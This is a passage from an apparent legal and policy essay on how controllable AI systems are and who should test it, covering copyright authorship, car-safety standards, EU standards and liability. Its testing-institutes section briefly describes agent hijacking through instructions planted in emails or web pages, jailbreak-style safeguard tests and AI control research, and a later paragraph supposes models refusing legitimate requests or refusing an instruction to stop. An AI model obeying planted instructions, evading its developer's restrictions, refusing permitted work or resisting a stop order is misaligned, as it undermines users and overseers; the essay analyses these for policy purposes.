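| Copyright | Registration examiners in the United States, and judges | Prompts and records, the vendor's manual, a few sample outputs | The claimant must prove authorship, though a U.S. certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid |
| Liability for harm | Experts hired by each side | Logs, company documents, repeated prompts | The injured person must prove fault or a defect, but EU courts can presume a defect, and the maker must prove a development-risk defence |
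| Medical devices | The maker, checked by the FDA or a European assessing body | Test sets with pass marks set in advance, clinical studies | The maker must prove safety and performance before sale |
| Autonomous weapons | The armed forces that will use them | Trials and legal reviews, often secret | Officials must satisfy their own government, and a prosecutor must prove any war crime |
| Recruitment, credit scoring and similar uses under the EU's AI Act | Mostly the provider | The provider's own documents and tests | The provider must show compliance, but following an official standard creates a presumption in its favour |

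The evidence is thinnest in copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office tested one prompt about a cat for its report and added a handful of other people's prompts in its brief against Allen. Suppose a model makes four pictures from one prompt, and all four lack a feature the user asked for. At 95% confidence, that shows only that the model misses the feature at least 47% of the time, so it may still include it in about half of its pictures. Parties to a lawsuit also choose examples that help them, as GEMA did with its recordings from Suno.

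The Office also relied on Midjourney's manual. A manual is good evidence of what a feature is supposed to do, but vendors write manuals to help customers and have no reason to count failures in them. A company could also promise customers precise results and then tell a court that nobody could have predicted the output.

Makers often assess their own products. The FDA at least sees the thresholds for passing and can reject a change control plan. Under the AI Act, the provider of a recruitment tool will generally assess it without any outside body, and armed forces don't have to show their weapons reviews to anyone else.

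Test results also go out of date when a model changes, but the legal question determines which version matters. Allen's case concerns what Midjourney could do in 2022, so a test of the latest version would be of little use to the court. The FDA needs evidence about the version that patients will use next. A court can test an old model only if the provider has kept it, and copyright law doesn't require providers to keep old models.

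### How many drivers could cope?

Car makers have worked on a narrower version of this problem since the 1990s. They ask whether an ordinary driver could avoid an accident if an electronic system in the car went wrong. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of such systems, turns the answer into a number. In its part on risk assessment, ISO (2018) sorts malfunctions by the share of average drivers, or other people on the road, who could avoid harm:

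- C0, controllable in general: the radio suddenly gets louder.
- C1, more than 99%: the steering column is blocked as the car pulls away, and the driver has to brake.
- C2, between 90% and 99%: the engine cuts out in a fast bend.
- C3, less than 90%: the brakes fail.

Engineers also rate how badly people could be hurt and how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The three ratings together determine how strict the development process must be, from ordinary quality management through levels A to D. For accidents that could kill, the levels are:

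| Share of driving time in the situation | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | B | C | D |
| 1% to 10% | A | B | C |
| Less than 1% | Ordinary | A | B |
| Very rare | Ordinary | Ordinary | A |

A maker therefore has less work to do if it claims that drivers can cope, which gives it a reason to overestimate their ability. Moving a hazard from C3 to C2 lowers the level by one step, the same reduction as if the dangerous situation arose about a tenth as often.

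NHTSA, the U.S. road safety agency, applied the scheme to a generic system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. For cars that steer and control their own speed but need an attentive driver, the agency rated a sudden loss of the system B if the driver was paying attention and D if not. It rated inattentive drivers separately because it knew that people misused such systems despite warnings in the owner's manual. One study that the agency cites found that distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after an alert, while others suggest that their attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road. A car going 120 kilometres an hour travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in ten seconds.

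NHTSA found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate controllability in highly automated cars, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals, so it assumed the worst class, C3. The standard has a similar default. Carmakers have to justify a rating only if it gives them credit for the driver's skill, so they need no evidence for a C3 rating.

### Twenty drivers, 29 or 299

To justify a C2 rating, a maker can test 20 people in the relevant situation. If all 20 pass, ISO accepts the result. The calculation is the same as for a run of error-free prescriptions in Utah. At 95% confidence, the lowest plausible share p of drivers who could cope is the one that would let n randomly chosen drivers all pass 5% of the time:

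pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 drivers, p is 0.861. The standard rounds this down to 85%, and both figures are below the 90% that C2 requires. A claim of 90% requires 29 drivers without a failure, and a claim of 99% requires 299.

| Drivers tested, with no failures | Share of drivers who can cope, at 95% confidence | Chance of passing if 95% can really cope | Chance of passing if 99% can really cope |
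|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86% | 36% | 82% |
| 29 | At least 90% | 23% | 75% |
| 299 | At least 99% | Almost none | 5% |

The test can misclassify a fault in either direction. A fault that only 89% of drivers could handle belongs in C3, but would still have about a 10% chance of passing with 20 drivers. A fault that 95% could handle belongs in C2, but would fail about two times in three. Allowing one failure makes good systems less likely to fail the test, but the maker then needs 46 drivers to support a claim that 90% of drivers can handle the fault.

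ISO accepts expert judgement for C1 because a test might need too many people, so the strongest claim about drivers can rest on the weakest evidence. Expert judgement is reasonable for some faults. For example, a test with 299 volunteers isn't needed to show that drivers can brake at walking pace. It is riskier for an unfamiliar system, because the experts have nothing comparable to judge from. Makers could learn more from each volunteer by measuring how far the car drifted and how quickly the driver responded. Twenty drivers who all stay near the middle of the lane are better evidence than 20 who barely stay on the road, even though the pass rate is the same.

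The 20-driver test comes from a European industry project called RESPONSE 3. The *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), released by the carmakers' association ACEA for advanced driver assistance systems, gives makers three ways to complete the final proof of control. They can convene a panel of experts from several disciplines, test people who don't know the system, or have the development team sign off on its own work.

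The industry wanted the code partly because fear of liability was delaying new products. The code quotes the EU's old definition of a defective product, and says that makers can use the code to show that they followed the best available procedures. EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), from the carmakers' research council, extends the approach to cars that do more of the driving. It came out of a project in which more than 750 people tested 70 vehicles in seven countries. The car codes show that an industry can agree on a method when it expects courts to ask for one, but that the method will suit the people who wrote it.

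### What carries over from drivers to users

The most useful idea in ISO 26262 is that control depends on both the person and the machine, so finding out whether drivers can cope requires testing drivers. Similarly, a benchmark that sends prepared prompts to an image model can't show how many people could have written them. The standard's default, which treats control as absent unless it is proven, also carries over. A provider who wants legal credit for its users' control could have to prove that they have it.

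The same arithmetic applies to AI outputs. Suppose a provider claims that 90% of users can change the colour of a dress in a picture without changing the face. If 29 randomly chosen users all succeed, that supports the claim. The provider couldn't replace them with one user who succeeded 29 times, because that user might be unusually skilled. The test needs many people to represent the users, and several attempts by each person to show how much the model's randomness affects the results.

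The main obstacle is that nobody has agreed on which tasks to test. For driving, NHTSA combined four variables (speed, type of road, whether the driver was making a manoeuvre, and whether pedestrians were present) to produce 48 realistic situations. The list leaves out a lot, but most engineers would recognise it as ordinary driving. No comparable list exists for what people ask of a chatbot or an image generator.

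Without a fixed list of tasks, the choice of what to test can decide the result. An image model might satisfy 95% of users who ask for a single object but 40% of those who ask for an exact number of objects. If half of the test tasks involve counting, the overall score is 67.5%. If only one in 20 does, the score is 92.25%, and the same model passes a 90% standard.

Sampling real conversations would help measure controllability, but providers hold the logs, which contain private information. The logs also record only what people typed, not what they wanted, so they leave out anyone who gave up on a task because the model kept failing at it. A driver's goal is much easier to identify, since nearly every driver wants to avoid a crash. Drivers have also passed a test of their own.

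ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and NHTSA's study left out cases where the electronics worked properly but the software misread the road. Most false statements from chatbots are like those cases, because nothing has broken. A tester can disconnect a lane-keeping system to see how drivers react, but to plant a realistic false answer, the tester must first decide what kinds of false answers to expect.

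These problems are smaller when the product has a narrow purpose. A tool that drafts discharge letters for a hospital has limited tasks and a known group of users, so its maker could write a fairly complete list. Copyright disputes can be narrower still. If a court can test the prompts and settings behind one picture, it doesn't need to know how well people control Midjourney in general.

### A standard about stopping

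One international document has controllability in its title. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification that organisations may choose to follow, defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how a system works. The system must be able to do two things:

- show the controller what state it is in, well enough for the controller to control it
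- accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

The specification covers how control passes from a machine to a person, how much time and energy that takes, and how to check that it works. This suits a warehouse robot, whose states might be "moving", "holding" and "stopped", because a tester can press the stop button in each state and time the response.

A text model is harder to describe as a set of states. ISO/IEC recommends that each state last long enough to test and that a defined set of operations can put the system into it. "Running" and "stopped" qualify, but "about to give a wrong dose" doesn't. An image generator with a progress display and a cancel button could arguably count as controllable under the specification's two conditions even if it ignored half of every prompt. The specification is therefore little help in judging whether a user determined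 an output closely enough for copyright, but it could be useful evidence in a dispute about whether an operator could have stopped a machine.

The ISO/IEC document also doesn't assume that the controller is a person. The controller could be another program, which may be the only workable choice for a system that acts in milliseconds. A certificate based on the document therefore would not by itself show that any human could intervene. ISO/IEC correctly describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, but oversight also requires someone to notice when intervention is needed.

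### Europe's unfinished standards

The European standards will matter more because they affect the burden of proof. Under the AI Act, an AI system that follows an official "harmonised" standard counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. If the standard on human oversight is weak, a system with weak oversight could therefore count as meeting the Act's oversight requirements.

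The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a new one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was out, on quality management, and Digital Policy Alert dates its entry into force to 14 October.

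Auditors use a quality management standard to check whether a company has sound procedures, not whether anyone can control the product. For example, the French company PIP for years filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system.

The draft on human oversight, which Germany's standards body DIN published in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is more relevant. DIN's consultation on it closed on 7 October. The draft covers how quickly a person must be able to react, what to do when nobody could react in time, and how supervisors can disregard, override or reverse an output. It treats testing for automation bias separately from making supervisors aware of it, which goes further than the wording of Article 14, though how much further depends on the final test. An experiment with planted errors would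 show whether supervisors catch mistakes, while a questionnaire would show only that they know they might miss some.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the same choice. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that supervisors had been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system had a stop button. This is easy to do, but it may not show whether these measures work. The physicians in the Pakistani trial, for example, would probably have satisfied the item on training.

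The alternative is to watch supervisors at work and record whether they detect errors and override them correctly. Langer and colleagues warn that such experiments need specialist staff, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled whether a new version of the software or a change of staff requires a new test. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment when the checklist results are unclear. This saves money, but it may select the wrong companies for experiments, since a company with excellent paperwork and inattentive supervisors would get clear results on the checklist. Auditors should also run experiments on a random sample of the companies that pass the checklist.

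Vague standards also cause problems. Langer and colleagues note that small companies may avoid AI because they can't tell what the law requires, while a company that has already bought a system can defend almost any form of oversight as the best available. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), issued interim guidance on oversight in December 2025 that referred companies to a single draft covering logging, transparency and oversight. By July 2026 the committee had divided these subjects among three drafts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards body. None of the major standards on that list is specifically about whether users can get the output they want.

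The standards bodies have tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they can skip the final vote if national members support a draft at the consultation stage. They then leave comments from that consultation for the next version. CMS reports that the plan also lets a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Postponing comments could be a problem for a test of automation bias, because companies may build their procedures around the first version.

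The public also has trouble following the work. In November, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness is especially important here because the people who write the standard partly decide what a provider will have to prove.

### What the testing institutes have measured

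In 2023, Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced AI. These are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most of their published model tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or how easily people can get past a model's safeguards. Safeguard tests measure the developer's control over the model, so when a hostile user steers it into explaining how to make a poison, that counts as a failure.

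The British institute also works on "AI control", which means ways to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to get around its developer's restrictions. This is close to intervention in the sense relevant to weapons law, but it has little bearing on whether an artist can determine details of an output, such as the colour of a dress.

The American institute has come closer to measuring users' control in its work on hijacking, in which an agent reading emails or web pages for its user follows instructions that somebody else put there. In January 2025 the institute reported that new attacks on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. These tests measure whether users keep control when a third party tries to take it, not how well the agent follows its user when nobody interferes. The jump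 from 11% to 81% also shows that an agent may score well only because the attacks used in the test were weak.

NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, ran a pilot programme called ARIA in which ordinary users tried chatbots on tasks such as planning meals for people with particular dietary needs. A programme like this could eventually give testers the list of situations they lack, though three or four tasks are far too few.

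Outside government, the best-known evaluators mainly study what models can do. METR, a research organisation in California, estimates the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which is closer to producibility than to steerability. University researchers have done more work with users. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested on their own, but people using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods at home.

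The models in that experiment date from 2024, so the gap may be smaller now. Its size still shows why a score from testing the model without users is poor evidence of what users can achieve with it. If a developer's lawyer cited the 95% in a case about bad medical advice, the figure would be accurate but almost irrelevant to how well the injured person could use the model.

### Public testers, private certifiers or expert witnesses

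A public laboratory could give every product the same test and publish the results, and it would have no customer to please. It could keep its test tasks secret until the test, so that developers couldn't train for them, and a law could give it access to logs and older versions of a model. These are strong reasons for public testing when a fault could hurt many people who never chose the product. But public laboratories depend on governments, whose priorities can change. In 2025, the U.S. government removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. A government may also have a stake in the result, as it does in Allen's lawsuit, where it is a party, and whenever its army buys a weapon.

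Accredited private laboratories can grow faster than a public agency. Thousands of AI products will need assessment, often by specialists in fields such as radiology or recruitment, and no public agency is likely to employ them all. Europe already uses private bodies to assess medical devices. However, the maker pays them and can look for a lenient one. Accreditation helps only if somebody checks the laboratories' results, for example by retesting some products and withdrawing approval from any laboratory that repeatedly misses faults.

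Expert evidence in individual cases has the advantage of addressing the question the court has to decide. A certificate showing that 90% of users can control an image editor doesn't show that Allen controlled a particular picture. An expert with the right model, settings and records could vary the instructions for that picture. The other side could then challenge the method, which makes it harder to hide a convenient choice of prompts.

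The cost of experts is a serious problem, especially for individuals. Walters, for example, never rebutted OpenAI's expert. A court can appoint a neutral expert, but the next claimant may have to pay for the same work again.

Who measures controllability should depend on when the law needs the answer. Before a device or weapon goes into use, there is no individual output to examine, so the law needs general tests. A public body should choose the test situations and pass marks, because those choices largely determine what passes, and private laboratories can carry out most of the tests. Military secrecy may require a separate body with security clearance to assess weapons, but it doesn't require the unit that wants a weapon to assess it. After an output has caused a dispute, an expert should test that output, using public methods where they exist.

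The party that holds the model and the logs should have to preserve them and make them available, regardless of who does the testing. Copyright law currently puts the burden of proving authorship on users, who may have neither. Requiring this of providers would leave that burden on users but give them a chance to meet it.

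## How should a rule change as AI systems become easier to steer?

Even a good test of control applies only to the version of the model tested, while a legal rule may stay in force for decades. If lawmakers base a rule on how much control people have, they have to decide how it will adapt as models change. They can leave each case to a judge, promise to revisit the question, write the rule so that it updates automatically, or stop relying on control altogether.

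### When a rule costs less than a standard

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their requirements are decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard required afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more effort to write. Standards tend to take more effort to obey and apply, because every driver, lawyer and judge has to work out what counts as reasonable.

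Whether a precise rule or a standard is cheaper overall depends on the number of disputes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency could write a precise rule about which prompts make someone an author. The tests needed to write it would cost $2 million, and each later dispute would cost $1,000 to resolve. A standard would cost $200,000 to write and $10,000 per dispute. The rule costs $1.8 million more at first but saves $9,000 per dispute, so it breaks even at 200 disputes. That takes 20 disputes a year if the rule lasts ten years, but 200 in a single year if new models make it obsolete within that time.

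The rapid progress of generative AI thus favours standards, but the large number of similar cases it produces favours rules. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. An illustrator selling a picture needs to know at the time of sale whether it has copyright, but under a standard the answer may come years later. Allen made his picture in 2022 and was still waiting for a ruling in late 2026.

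Court decisions normally make a standard clearer over time. Once a judge has decided what speed is reasonable on an icy bridge, the next driver can look it up. This works less well for AI, because the first decision may concern a program that hardly anyone still uses.

Kaplow also distinguishes the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule can be very detailed, like the car industry's table of controllability ratings. "Prompts never make anyone an author" is a simple rule, and it would be wrong whenever a prompt determined a picture's expression. The Motion Picture Association warned the U.S. Copyright Office that prompts might become so detailed that they supplied the substance of the output. A more detailed rule would lead to fewer mistakes of this kind, but it would take more work to write and have more parts that could go out of date.

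### Ways to keep a rule up to date

An open standard needs no updating, because a judge hears evidence about the tool that the person actually used. The judge can also consider details that no rule-maker anticipated. But two judges can disagree about similar facts, as the courts in Beijing and Munich probably would have over Li's portrait, and only people who can afford a lawsuit get an answer.

The U.S. Copyright Office based its conclusion about prompts on current technology and left room for a different answer later. This lets it give thousands of applicants the same answer without a new investigation for each. But the Office doesn't have to revisit the conclusion by any particular date, so it could remain in place after the technology has changed.

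A scheduled review would fix that. The Office already runs one in another part of copyright law. Every three years it recommends exceptions to the ban on breaking digital locks, and each exception lapses unless the government renews it. If the finding about prompts lapsed in the same way, the Office would have to test new models to keep it. But three years may be far too long for image models, and a review that finds no change still costs money and favours groups that can send lawyers.

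Some laws change in effect without any review. The development-risk defence in European product liability depends on the best knowledge accessible at the time, so a maker's position changes whenever researchers learn how to find a new kind of fault. This suits safety duties because makers can follow the research more easily than legislators can. However, nobody can look up what such a clause requires on a given day. A small developer might learn in court that it had lost the defence because of a method published a month before the accident.

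Approving changes in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans, gives more certainty. This could also work outside medicine. For example, the Copyright Office could announce that once a test shows that 90% of ordinary users can set the position of an object with a certain tool, it will presume that people who specified a position determined it. The rule would then change on the day of the test result. But such plans cover only the developments that their writers anticipated. A plan written in 2022 would probably have covered longer prompts but not steering the tool by drawing arrows on the picture.

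That example also relies on a numerical threshold, which a testing body would set and measure tools against. Thresholds are easy to apply, and developers know what to aim for, but they may train a model too narrowly on the kinds of tasks in the test. A tool that scores 89.9% would also get the opposite treatment from one that scores 90.1%, even though a repeat of the test could reverse their order.

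A rule that ignores control doesn't need to change as AI systems become easier to steer. Strict liability and the British provision on computer-generated works both come close to ignoring it. But control is often evidence of something else that matters, such as who created a picture or who could have prevented an accident. Ignoring control makes more sense when a rule aims to compensate victims than when it aims to identify an author.

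Lawmakers can combine these methods. In copyright, a judge could decide each case under an open standard, starting from a presumption based on published tests. The presumption could expire after two years unless someone repeated the tests. People would then have a provisional answer when they made a picture, and an old test could not bind a court for long.

### One improvement in every field

Suppose a new model follows detailed instructions 95% of the time, where the old one managed 60%. These figures, and all the others in this example, are invented. If each instruction succeeds or fails independently, the improvement is much larger for long prompts than for short ones:

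| Instructions in the prompt | Chance the old model follows them all | Chance the new model follows them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | 8% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 36% |
| 50 | Almost none | 8% |

Suppose an illustrator specifies 20 features of a market scene. On average, the old model's picture includes 12 of them and the new model's includes 19. If the features are specific enough to count as expression, the illustrator can claim more elements of the picture than before. But if the scene has 100 noticeable features, the new model still determines 81 of them, so the improvement doesn't make the illustrator the author of the whole scene.

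The same improvement can create a duty for the maker of a health chatbot. Suppose the chatbot's wrong doses for children cause $1 million of harm a year. The developer could instruct the model to pass every question about children's doses to a pharmacist, and keeping one on call would cost $700,000 a year. The old model would follow the instruction 60% of the time and prevent $600,000 of harm, which is less than the pharmacist would cost. The new model would prevent $950,000 of harm, so a developer who left the instruction out would now be careless under the formula American judges use for reasonable care. People suing a company that kept selling the old model could also point to the new one as a safer alternative design.

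Some fault also moves to users as models become easier to steer. A caterer who asks a chatbot for a menu without mentioning a guest's nut allergy is more at fault if they know the new model would have taken it into account. The omission mattered less with the old model, because mentioning the allergy would have helped only 60% of the time. If the caterer did mention the allergy and the new model failed to account for it, fault moves towards the developer, because relying on the model had become more reasonable. The caterer should read the recipe in either case.

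Some medical software becomes easier to approve as models get better at following instructions. For example, a program that drafts radiology reports might let the radiologist specify which measurements to include. If the new model follows 95% of 400 test instructions, its maker can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 93%. The maker could then set a pass mark of 90% in a change control plan and expect good versions to pass. With the old model, radiologists would have to correct the drafts for two instructions in every five. Even the new rate would be unacceptable for insulin dosing, because the model would depart from one instruction in 20.

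An autonomous weapon that obeyed an order to avoid hospitals 95% of the time would be safer than one that obeyed 60% of the time, though still very dangerous. Neither figure affects Heyns's objection that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people. Someone who accepts that objection has no reason to relax a ban on weapons that target people, even if the models become perfect. A law that classified the new model as "controllable" for every purpose would therefore be wrong for at least the insulin pump and the weapon.

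### Available control and exercised control

Steerability measures what users can achieve, but better models may lead them to attempt less. Suppose the illustrator used to write 30 instructions because short prompts gave ugly results. With steerability at 60%, about 18 of the specified features appeared in the picture. The new model has 95% steerability and makes an attractive picture from four instructions, so the illustrator writes only four, and about four specified features appear. The illustrator now determines far less of the picture, even though steerability has risen.

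The U.S. Copyright Office warned that users' control might shrink if systems got better at optimising prompts automatically. It considers the lack of control even clearer when a system rewrites the prompt internally. In a footnote to its report, the Office also observes that a system whose contribution was merely mechanical would raise questions about how useful AI was for creative work. Many people use image generators because they don't want to decide everything.

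Agents widen the gap between what the user decides and what the system decides. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes research agents that judge which sources are credible, weigh conflicting evidence and structure the report, while the user decides only what the report is for. In an earlier version of their argument, they also say that an agent might use different sources from the ones the user specified. The user could perhaps supervise each step, but would then lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

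Copyright should depend on the control a person actually exercised, because having the opportunity to make a choice doesn't make someone its author. Allen's 624 prompts to a crude model may have determined more of his picture than a two-line prompt to an excellent model would have. Liability depends much more on the control someone could have exercised. A developer who could easily have added a filter can't defend itself by saying that it left the model alone, and a commander who could have narrowed a drone's search area has to justify not doing so.

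A laboratory's score for a tool measures only available control, so someone claiming copyright would still need records of the session.

### Rare failures, refusals and older pictures

An average can rise while the results for some instructions get worse. Suppose 96% of instructions say what to include and 4% say what to leave out, and the old model follows both kinds 60% of the time. If the new model follows the first kind 98% of the time and the second kind 23% of the time, its average rises to 95%, but a user who writes "no nuts" was safer with the old model. A threshold for a product that could hurt people should therefore apply separately to each kind of instruction that is dangerous to get wrong.

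Users may also check less carefully as failures become rarer. Suppose an old model makes mistakes in 40% of its outputs, and its users check everything and catch 90% of those mistakes. Then 4% of its outputs contain a mistake that nobody caught. If a new model makes mistakes in only 5% of its outputs, but its users trust it and catch only 10% of them, that share rises to 4.5%. A regulator would need to measure this share before cutting back human checks because a model had improved.

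Refusals also complicate the score. Suppose a model fails to carry out 50 of 1,000 instructions, but 30 of these are requests for help with poisons that its developer trained it to refuse. Counting all 50 as failures would give developers a reason to remove safeguards. Leaving out the refusals gives 20 failures in 970, or about 2%. Testers would still have to check whether the refusals were justified, since a model might also refuse to write a murder scene for a novelist. Refusing an instruction to stop should count as a failure however the developer explains it. If a user defeats a safeguard through persistent trickery, courts have a good reason to hold that user responsible for more of the result.

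The law also has to deal with works made before the models improved. If the Copyright Office decided in 2028 that writing prompts could make someone an author, that would not show that Allen had controlled Midjourney in 2022. Copyright lasts so long that courts may still have to decide how much control a user had many decades later, when no working copy of the old model may exist.

Control is good evidence of authorship only if the person also thought of what they asked for, so remaking an old picture with a better tool wouldn't solve the problem. Allen could now describe *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* to a new model, figure by figure, until it produced an almost identical image. He would have excellent control over the second picture, but Midjourney supplied many of the features he would be describing when it made the first.

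Product safety works differently because a maker's duties can continue. Under the European directive, a developer's duties continue for a chatbot it can still update.

### Replacing the control test in copyright

Because of these difficulties, some scholars have looked for a basis for copyright that doesn't require courts to measure control. Their proposals lead to different results for Tung Tung Sahur, a well-known Italian Brainrot character that resembles a cartoon stick. Its creator made it with seven prompts, according to *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026).

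One proposal is to protect what people adopt or select. A user who examines the results and accepts one has exercised creative judgement, so that result would belong to the user. A Christian publishers' association compared the process to a painter dabbing at a canvas until it looks right, while the Authors Guild compared it to repeatedly spinning a roulette wheel. The rule would work equally well for good and bad models because it depends on the user's judgement of the result, not on how the result came about.

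The law professor Daniel Gervais replied with the example of someone who goes into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one. The customer has an idea and good taste, but didn't paint the picture. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who studied the theory in 2019, object that if adoption alone were enough for authorship, adopters would in effect own ideas. In *AI Authorship Revisited*, a 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, the law professor Pamela Samuelson argues that the theory also conflicts with the Supreme Court's requirement of human creativity in *Feist*.

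The gallery example is convincing when a user makes a single choice. It is less convincing when each choice affects the next set of pictures, because a gallery's pictures don't change in response to a customer's choice. But if selection deserves protection because it shapes later pictures, the user's claim depends on having steered the result, and a court would again have to assess control.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a presumption of human authorship for cases where nobody can separate the human and machine contributions. The applicant would name the person who directed the work, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a person had reviewed the final version. Clear evidence that the system had worked without meaningful human direction would defeat the presumption. Tung Tung Sahur's creator would probably benefit if adequate records existed. The presumption would affect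 registration and evidence but not whether copyright exists, because the Berne Convention, an international treaty, bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities.

They would apply the same principle to harm by relying less on tracing causes and more on strict or no-fault liability, especially for dangerous uses. Companies that tested and monitored their systems well could face less liability. This combination is attractive because the business that benefits from an agent would also bear its risks.

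They reject tests of "meaningful control" in copyright because such tests require unworkable distinctions, but a court applying their proposed presumption would still have to decide whether the human direction was meaningful. They also suggest using statistics to estimate how much of a work the prompts explain. If that succeeded, courts would have less need to treat the human and AI contributions as inseparable. The presumption is still useful because it changes who loses when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be.

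Cooper (2025), in *The AI Authorship Distraction*, would drop thresholds based on AI use altogether. Copyright would cover anything that is plainly an original literary or artistic work and whose stated author nobody disputes. Cooper, a musician who uses AI tools, points out that creative software now contains so many AI features that disclosing their use reveals almost nothing. Officials also can't audit how every song was made, so a rule that takes rights away from people who admit using AI rewards those who hide it. Differing national thresholds could also leave the same song protected in one country and free to copy in another.

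Samuelson supports the point about honesty, observing in a column that Thaler could easily have registered his picture if he had kept quiet about the machine. The best reply is that litigation provides a second check, because a claimant who sues may have to answer questions and produce files. Zhou lost the dispute over the cat pendant for lack of records. Litigation won't catch everyone, but many laws are worth having even though some people break them.

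Cooper's proposal also raises a problem of scale, because some generators can produce music faster than anyone can listen to it. If every plausible song had full copyright, one company could own millions and accuse later songwriters of copying them. Cooper accepts that courts would have to reconsider how similar two works must be before one infringes the other. Platforms have begun to set their own limits. Guan (2026) reports that Amazon's self-publishing service capped daily uploads after receiving many poor AI-generated books, and that it now requires authors to disclose AI-generated text and images, a rule that burdens even those who wrote most of a book themselves.

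Another option is a separate, shorter right. Ukraine has one that lasts 25 years, as the European Parliament briefing *Copyright of AI-generated works* notes. With this right, the maker of Tung Tung Sahur could stop others from copying it for a limited time without proving authorship. Supporters can argue that this protects useful investment and reserves full copyright for human expression.

COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for the public domain (the stock of works anyone may use), opposes a new exclusive right in AI-generated outputs. Its *Submission to the CSPLA questionnaire on AI-generated outputs* (2025) argues that existing rights of this kind reward investment and effort, not automated production. Its *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs* adds that there is no evidence that Europe needs a new right. The U.S. Copyright Office also concluded that the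 case for one had not been made. A short term reduces the burden on the public but doesn't remove it. Someone who generated 1,000 pictures a day for 25 years would hold rights in about nine million of them. A legislature that wanted such a right should at least require proof of real investment and let other people keep similar pictures they had generated independently.

The last proposal is to give raw outputs no protection, so anyone could use Tung Tung Sahur as it came out of the generator. Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, argues that people who want copyright must justify it, and that the usual justifications fail. Machines don't need incentives, and users already have commercial reasons to polish their work. Users do work on their prompts, but the model turns the idea into expression. The result doesn't embody the user's personality either, because it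 comes from statistical sampling. Elmahjub thinks a right that lasted for less time would still create costs and uncertainty over who owned what.

The argument about incentives would still hold with better models, and may become stronger as pictures get cheaper to make. The other two arguments depend heavily on how much the model decides. Elmahjub writes that sampling breaks the causal link between the user's intention and the work. But the link remains for any feature that appears whenever the user asks for it, as amber eyes might on the owl pitchers.

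Elmahjub would also protect what people add by selecting, arranging and altering outputs, and would have courts examine prompts and editing logs to identify those additions. They are easy to identify when someone paints over a printed image, but much harder when the person makes every alteration by typing another instruction, because the edited picture is then also a raw output.
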